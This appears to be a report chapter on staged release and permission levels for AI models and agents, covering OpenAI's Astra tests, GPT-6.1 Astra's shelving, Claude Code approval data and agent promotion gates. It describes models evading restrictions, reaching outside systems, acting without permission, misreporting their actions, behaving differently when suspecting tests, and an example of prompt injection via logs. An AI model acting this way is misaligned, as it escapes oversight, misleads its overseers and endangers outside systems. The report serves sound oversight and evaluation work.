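OpenAI came closest to shadow mode by replaying old work. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to earlier models and went through these steps:

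1. It kept each conversation as it was, up to the model's last turn.
2. It had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new last turn.
3. When a model tried to use a tool, another AI simulated the result, so nothing real changed.
4. A monitor graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Grade 3 means something that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

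Astra received 34 flags at grade 3, or about one per 1,600 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, a gap too large to be due to chance. Like Uber's comparison of a current model with its shadow, the test shows which of two versions does better without using a human decision as the standard.

Neither model received a grade 4, which is for behaviour that forms part of a wider harmful plan. By the rule of three, 54,218 tasks without a grade 4 are compatible with a true rate as high as one in 18,000. If customers gave Astra a million similar tasks a day (an invented figure), that rate would mean about 55 cases a day. The bound assumes that the monitor misses nothing and that customers' work resembles that of OpenAI's staff, which the company doubts.

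The models may also have behaved better because they suspected they were being tested. Astra's reasoning mentioned this possibility in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original work, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model's reasoning mentioned it, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This check would miss any suspicion that a model didn't write down.

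Several times in 2026, AI agents being tested or trained reached computer systems outside the laboratory, including some that belonged to other organisations. Unlike a hospital's prediction tool, an agent has to act to be tested, so the test is harmless only if the barriers around the agent work.

### Internal use paused and restored

In the first half of 2026, some OpenAI staff were using a model built to work alone for very long periods. It had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, but it also kept trying to get around restrictions where earlier models had stopped. OpenAI's tests hadn't revealed this because they were designed for models that do shorter tasks, and a long series of steps can have a bad result even if each step looks acceptable.

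OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company then paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it until the user has checked it. Staff then replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and staff judged all the missed actions to be of low severity.

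OpenAI then restored access for a limited group, with the monitoring in place. Several weeks later, in July, it reported no serious evasion of the safeguards since restoring access.

The replay is encouraging, but it was not a very demanding test because it covered a small set of situations and OpenAI had built the safeguards with failures like these in mind. The Toronto team in section 4 dealt with the same problem by running a second silent trial. OpenAI's equivalent was to resume internal use, but it has published no figures for that use.

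### Training pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI has also paused work on models before anyone could use them. After the most serious case of agents reaching external systems, it paused some of its most advanced training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks. It improved the isolation and monitoring of its training computers and raised its alignment standards. Larger training runs for future versions stayed on hold longer, and the biggest restarted on 28 August.

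In September an agent that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot during training. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the company did not stop the training run until about two and a half hours later. A monitor protects outsiders only once a person or another program responds to its alert. OpenAI then halted training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had added precautions.

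Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests the model carried on without asking for permission or gave an inaccurate account of its actions.

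The new model also gave up less often when a task became difficult, and Jain told the Wall Street Journal that this persistence is hard to combine with respect for limits. The long-horizon model had the same strengths and faults. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company will look for the cause and keep refining the underlying model.

Shelving a model is easiest before release, because no customer depends on it yet. GPT-6.1 Astra's planned October launch was cancelled, and as of November OpenAI is not known to have released the model. Anthropic's comparison table for Mythos 5.2, published after the cancellation, still lists GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's general model.

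### The case for learning through release

OpenAI argues that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". For example, a few employees found faults in its long-horizon model that the company's tests had missed, and OpenAI could withdraw the model before any customer had it. Further laboratory testing would have relied on the same tests, which couldn't detect the problem. Customers can continue the gradual release within their own organisations by first limiting Astra to approved websites and applications.

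A small first group will probably miss rare failures, and its experience is a good guide to the next group's only if the two groups are similar. OpenAI's engineers may notice that a coding agent has exceeded its instructions, but a customer who can't program may not. Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo what people did with it while they had access.

### Who judges whether a model is ready

The main objection is that the developer writes the conditions, runs most of the tests and decides whether the model has passed. It also earns money from a release and falls behind rivals while it waits. With these incentives, a developer can easily decide that it has met a vague condition. OpenAI's framework, for example, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the company decides what is sufficient.

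OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence on the other side, since the company gave up a planned launch because of its own tests. But it hasn't published the scores or the standard that the model missed, so outsiders can't tell how far short it fell, or whether GPT-6 Astra, which customers already use, would have passed.

Outside evaluators can supply some of what is missing. OpenAI used several for Astra, and their results didn't always match OpenAI's own. OpenAI found that Astra was far more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authority. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave both models difficult cyber-security exercises in a simulated setting where internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed an attack on outside software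 suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are for GPT-6 Astra, which is already on sale, and not for the GPT-6.1 Astra named in the article's title.

Both findings could be true. AISI ran its tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and a more capable model will complete more of its attacks even if it attempts the same number. The wording of the rules also made a large difference. In one comparison, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly excluded it. Astra often noted that the setting might be simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected its behaviour. The results suggest that Astra usually obeys a clear prohibition but may take advantage of a missing one, which matters to customers because they rarely write out every prohibition.

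OpenAI included AISI's findings in the system card at launch, but not the unfavourable comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison became public later. An evaluator that can publish its own results is therefore a better check than one whose results appear only in the developer's report.

Evaluators also need time. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had three days with a nearly finished version of Astra. It saw little misbehaviour, but about half of the samples at the model's highest setting included a stated suspicion that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. AISI couldn't finish its tests of how well monitors can follow Astra when it works as an agent.

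None of these organisations had the power to approve or block the release, unlike the FAA with low-visibility landings and Utah's AI office with Doctronic. AISI and Apollo could warn OpenAI about Astra, but the company's leaders could release it anyway.

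## Software agents given permission to act in steps

An AI laboratory decides who may use a model. A company that connects the model to its own systems also has to decide what the model may change there. Suppose the online shop from section 1 installs an agent to look after the servers behind its website. With enough access, the agent could restart a frozen server, but it could also delete the customer database. The shop can widen its authority in four steps:

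| Step | What the agent may do | What the engineer does |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Search logs and measurements | Decides what is wrong and fixes it |
| Propose | Recommend a specific change, such as restarting server 12 | Makes the change or rejects it |
| Act with approval | Make the change once the engineer agrees | Approves each change beforehand |
| Act alone on reversible tasks | Make changes from an agreed list that it can undo | Sets the list, checks afterwards and handles everything else |

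Even permission to read carries some risk. In *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey of AI systems that keep online services running, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) warn that text in the logs can manipulate an agent's choice of tools. For example, an attacker could type an instruction into a web form, and the agent might later read it in the log and obey it.

### Testing an agent that must not change anything

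A shadow stage is harder to arrange for an agent than for a system that only sorts refund claims, because the agent works by changing things and looking at the result. The shop has to either block those changes or simulate them.

If the shop blocks the agent's actions, the agent orders a restart and nothing happens. When it checks again, the server is still frozen, or an engineer has fixed it in some other way. The agent's second decision then no longer follows from its first. The Bluebird team had the same problem with live radar. A simulator can report that the restart worked and let the agent carry on, but the quality of the test then depends on how accurate the simulator is.

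GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, guidance from the company that hosts many of the world's software projects, deals with this by separating two kinds of test. Its ladder for automated workflows has these steps:

1. *Report only.* The workflow reads the project and writes a report.
2. *Staged.* It prepares the exact changes it would make, and the people who maintain the project preview them.
3. *Shadow evaluation.* It really makes the changes, but in a separate copy that nobody depends on.
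4. *Direct writes.* The same workflow changes the live project.

The staged step is the closest to shadow mode as section 1 defined it, although the name of the next step suggests otherwise. The staged step tests the workflow's decisions. GitHub recommends the third step only when a team also needs to test write operations.

Previewing an agent's proposed actions separately can miss conflicts between them that a trial in a separate copy of the project could reveal. In a hypothetical case, two users report the same bug within a second of each other, and the agent's workflow starts once for each report. One run proposes closing report A as a duplicate of B, and the other proposes closing B as a duplicate of A. Each proposal looks sensible in a preview, but carrying out both leaves no open report of a real bug.

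Because nobody else works in the copy, the team can't see how the agent's changes might conflict with an engineer's, or how users react when the agent closes their report.

GitHub also advises teams to save each prediction when the workflow makes it, rather than reconstruct it from logs later. Teams should also record whether a trusted person or another program reversed a change, because only some reversals show that the agent was wrong. The advice is sensible, but the guide doesn't report results from teams that followed it.

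### Narya: automatic repairs in Microsoft's cloud

The best evidence about letting software repair live systems is several years old and doesn't involve a language model. Microsoft's Azure cloud service rents out *virtual machines* (VMs), simulated computers that share a physical server. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes Narya, a system that predicts which servers are about to fail and acts before they do.

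In one example, a server was predicted to fail with a probability of 0.7, but nobody acted on the prediction. The server crashed 31 hours later and took 17 virtual machines offline. Azure took another 74 minutes to recreate them elsewhere.

Azure had previously treated every such warning the same way. It stopped placing new machines on the server, tried to move the existing ones while they ran, waited seven days, forced any that remained to move, and sent the server for repair. If the server was still healthy after seven days, the forced move interrupted customers unnecessarily. Azure also couldn't tell whether another response would have worked better, because it never tried one.

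For each suspect server, Narya chose at random from a short list of actions, such as doing nothing, blocking new customers' machines, moving the existing ones or restarting the server's software. It counted how often customers' machines were interrupted after each action. A simple version kept the odds of each action fixed until one was clearly better. A more advanced version shifted the odds towards whatever was working but occasionally tried the alternatives in case conditions changed.

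Across nine experiments on live servers, Narya reduced interruptions by an average of 26% compared with the fixed plan. Levy and colleagues estimate that choosing the best action every time would have reduced them by 35%. These figures include interruptions that Narya itself causes, so restarting healthy servers would worsen its score.

Shadow mode couldn't have produced this result, because Azure would never have seen the effects of the actions Narya chose. But experimenting on live servers meant that some customers' machines got the worse action while Narya was still learning which action was better.

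A company has to re-examine an agent's permission when the systems around it change, even if the agent stays the same. For example, engineers once treated a drop in a processor's speed as a warning of failure, but a later improvement might lower the speed to save energy. An agent that kept acting on the old signal would then disturb healthy servers.

Microsoft's *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime* describes a successor that began operating in 2024 and reduced reboots by a further 36%. That figure covers a whole system for detecting faults and repairing servers, so it isn't comparable with Narya's 26%.

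### Few language-model agents have tested authority to act

Zhao and colleagues examined 22 systems built on language models and classified each by the most it had done in a test, whatever its designers intended:

| What the system did | Systems |
|---|---:|
| Gave advice based on information supplied to it | 14 |
| Chose its own searches but changed nothing | 6 |
| Made changes after a person approved each one | 0 |
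| Made certain changes alone | 2 |

Twelve of the 22 had evidence from real deployments or user studies, but most of it concerned advice or investigation. One, SCELM, assessed software changes for eleven months without the power to act on them. Another, FLASH, diagnosed 250 real incidents, but its developers replaced its tools' output with prepared answers during the test.

The evidence for the two systems that acted alone is much weaker than the evidence for Narya. Nissist carries out the actions its software supports and leaves the rest to the engineer. Twenty engineers tried it on five incidents. STRATUS can undo its own changes, so its designers argue that it won't leave a service worse off. Their guarantee assumes that nobody else is changing the service at the same time, and this assumption is unlikely to hold if an engineer is working on the same fault. They tested STRATUS on benchmarks,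 not on a live service.

Zhao and colleagues found no controlled comparison of results in live use for any of the 22. The zero in the table is also striking, because cautious companies are usually advised to have a person approve each action. But the survey covers published research up to August 2026 on running online services, and companies may use more powerful agents without publishing papers on them.

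A wrong diagnosis matters more once an agent can act on it. In one benchmark cited in the survey, the systems named the faulty service in 76.0% of cases but found the complete set of causes in only 20.7%. If a new release of a payment service slowly fills the memory, an agent that restarts the service will make it faster for a while, and its record will show a successful repair, but the fault will remain. The shop should count a repair as successful only if the service stays healthy afterwards.

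### How Claude Code users change their approval habits

More evidence about approval comes from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. It originally asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent, let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users.

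Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but now do so by stepping in when something goes wrong. The figures are consistent with this but don't prove it. Users who no longer approve actions can correct the agent only by interrupting it, so interruptions would probably rise even if they watched less carefully. Users most often interrupted to supply missing information or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

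None of this measures whether the agent had become more reliable. People who reach 750 sessions kept using the product, so they may have been more satisfied or confident from the start. Even a user's own good experience is weak evidence about rare disasters. By the rule of three, 500 commands without damage are compatible with a rate as high as one destructive command in every 167.

Some of Anthropic's evidence comes closer to measuring reliability. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic's own staff doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The success rate is the more useful figure, because interventions also fall when people stop checking.

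Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to run a command or take a similar action. Most commands are harmless, so this rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

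A separate program that checks each action blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only 6 that the program missed, so using both would have blocked 943. In August 2026 Anthropic made this automatic check the default for most individual and team customers.

These are Anthropic's own figures for a product it sells. The testers weren't working on their own projects, where they would have had something to lose, and the test used only commands that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous. The program also missed about one in nine of those commands. Still, the gap is so large that a company shouldn't count a stream of approvals as proof that someone is checking.

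Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented and 3% of the individual actions. They evidently read the plans, though some may have rejected them only because they preferred another approach. An engineer who approves one repair plan is therefore likely to be a better safeguard than one who approves its 40 commands separately.

If the automatic check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code can return to asking the user to approve each action. This puts a person back in charge when the agent is performing poorly, although that person may still approve too readily.

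### What an agent can do and what it may do

Users who turn off approvals change the agent's permission but not its abilities. Feng and colleagues made this distinction in general terms. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the oil company ExxonMobil applies it.

The company rates each system from 1 to 5 on capability (what it can do) and on permission (what it may do). The capability rating sets an upper limit on the permission rating. Reviewers then consider how much harm a mistake could cause, whether it could be reversed and who would be responsible for it. If the risk is too high, they lower the permission rating until the risk is acceptable.

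Two of the company's systems have permission one level below their ability:

- One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could work towards a goal unsupervised, but a person has to approve important repairs, because a bad one can corrupt other data that depend on it.
- The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision, but the company only lets it give advice. If engineers install the wrong size of equipment down a well, they can't undo the mistake.

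Zheng and colleagues call the data repairs reversible but warn that a bad repair can go unnoticed. Engineers can restore a damaged table in minutes, but they cannot undo a decision that somebody made from it the day before. A company should therefore ask how long a mistake could go undetected, as well as whether the software has an undo command, before putting an action on the list of reversible tasks.

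Because the two ratings are separate, the company can more easily limit an agent to advice if it has permission to act and starts causing trouble. The company doesn't first have to determine whether the model has become worse. The paper describes how the company made its decisions but gives no figures on whether they prevented any accidents.

### The Digital Apprentice: promotion one skill at a time

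*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes a rule for when an agent should get more authority, applied separately to each skill. The shop's agent could restart servers on its own but still need approval to redirect customers' traffic. After a period of observation, each skill moves through three tiers: private drafts, proposals that a person approves, and independent action.

The rule divides the agent's work on a skill into successive batches of equal size. For each batch, it calculates a correction rate:

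ρ = outputs that a person had to correct ÷ all outputs in the batch

A skill moves up if

C1 and C2 and (no scorer or Q1) and H = 1

where

- C1 means that ρ is lower than it was three batches earlier;
- C2 means that ρ is no higher than a fixed limit;
- Q1 means that enough outputs reach a minimum quality score, and it applies only if the company has a reliable way to score them;
- H = 1 means that a person has authorised the promotion.

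The system demotes a skill automatically, with no authorisation needed, if ρ rises above a second limit or the work becomes too unlike what the agent has seen before. To regain its tier, the skill has to meet all the conditions again.

Suppose the shop uses batches of 100 proposals, has no scorer, and sets the limits at 5% for promotion and 10% for demotion (all figures are invented).

| Batch | Corrections to restarts | Corrections to traffic changes |
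|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 12 | 20 |
| 2 | 9 | 18 |
| 3 | 7 | 17 |
| 4 | 4 | 14 |

After batch 4, restarts meet both conditions, because their correction rate has fallen from 12% to 4%, which is within the 5% limit. The head engineer can now let the agent restart servers alone. The rate for traffic changes has also fallen, but at 14% it is above the limit, so they still need approval. If a later batch of restarts has 11 corrections, the agent automatically loses its permission to restart servers alone.

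Under this rule, an agent with no corrections in any batch could never move up, because its correction rate couldn't fall any further. Nor could a skill whose rate stayed at 2%. The shop could fix this by accepting either an improvement or a consistently low rate. It should also use larger batches, since 4 corrections in 100 are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 1% to 10%.

A more serious problem is that the rule depends on how closely the reviewer checks the agent's work. Suppose the agent gets 20 restarts wrong in every batch. The engineer catches 60% of the mistakes in the first batch but only 20% in the fourth, because she has stopped reading closely. The table would again show corrections falling from 12 to 4, and the agent would be promoted without having improved.

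Weber and Taneja recognise this danger and recommend planting known mistakes among the proposals. If the engineer catches 5 of 25 planted mistakes, she is probably missing about 80% of the real ones too, so if she corrects 4 real mistakes, there are probably about 20 in total. The estimate works only if the planted mistakes are as hard to spot as the real ones, and the shop has to make sure none of the planted mistakes takes effect.

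The same weakness affects demotion. Once the agent restarts servers on its own, nobody reads every decision, so the correction rate counts only the mistakes that someone happens to notice. For automatic demotion to work, the shop would need to keep reviewing a random sample of the agent's decisions.

Weber and Taneja ran a pilot in which one AI model answered 40 to 60 prompts in each condition and another scored the answers. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after they gave the first model organised material about an expert's methods, which suggests the material helped. The pilot didn't test the promotion rule, since no skill was promoted or demoted and the scores included no corrections from human reviewers.

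### The AI Autonomy Coefficient: counting every disagreement

Mairittha and colleagues designed the gate described in section 1 for a different purpose, to expose companies that sell a product as AI while hidden workers do most of the job. For a system already in use, their coefficient is the share of decisions that the AI makes alone. One system they describe scored 0.38, and human work took up more than 90% of the resources spent on decisions.

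The trouble starts in the shadow phase, where every disagreement counts as a task that needs a human:

α = (all tasks − tasks on which the AI and the human disagree) ÷ all tasks

Suppose the shop's staff send 1,000 fault reports to its technical teams, 250 of them to the wrong team. The shop tests two agents on the same reports, with a pass mark of 0.8 (the figures are invented).

| | Reports sent to the wrong team | Disagreements with staff | α | Result |
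|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Agent that is always right | 0 | 250 | 0.75 | Fails |
| Agent that copies the staff | 250 | 0 | 1.00 | Passes |

The better agent's developers would have to rework it to pass, and the quickest way would be to teach it the staff's mistakes. The shop can avoid this by first deciding whether the agent or the staff were right in each disagreement.

An earlier test on stored data has a similar fault. It counts decisions in which the AI's confidence exceeds a threshold, whether or not they are correct, so an overconfident model scores better than a cautious one.

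Weber and Taneja did not try their promotion rule on a real product, but Mairittha and colleagues tried their gate on one. Their single case shows only that developers raised the score until the system passed, not that the new version made fewer mistakes than the old one or than the staff.

### Gates that count harmful errors

Recidiviz, a non-profit organisation that makes software for American prison and probation services, uses a rule based on harm. One of its tools transcribes and summarises officers' meetings with the people they supervise. It acts on nothing itself, but a false note about drug use could cost somebody their freedom. Inagaki (2026), in *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully*, sets out the phases:

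| Phase | Officers using the tool | Meetings per week | What Recidiviz staff review |
|---|---|---:|---|
| 1 | 1–2, with Recidiviz staff present | 20 | Every output |
| 2 | Up to 5 | 50 | Every output |
| 3 | Up to 10 | 200 | 10%, including every output flagged as a problem |
| 4 | Up to 20 | No limit | A sample |

Reviewers separate errors that could lead to a wrong official decision from those that are only a nuisance. The rate of each kind has to fall below a set limit before the tool moves to the next phase, and the limits get stricter with each phase. The tool goes back a phase if there is a sustained rise in errors.

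From phase 2, a second AI system also checks the outputs, and staff use their own reviews to train and test that system. At the phase 3 limit, people read about 20 outputs a week, the same as in phase 1, although the tool is handling ten times as many meetings. Safety then depends much more on the second system flagging the right outputs.

Inagaki doesn't give the error limits or any results, so outsiders can't judge how strict the gates are. To rule out a harmful error rate above 1% of meetings, Recidiviz would need about 300 reviewed outputs with no harmful errors. Under the weekly cap in phase 2, collecting them would take at least six weeks.
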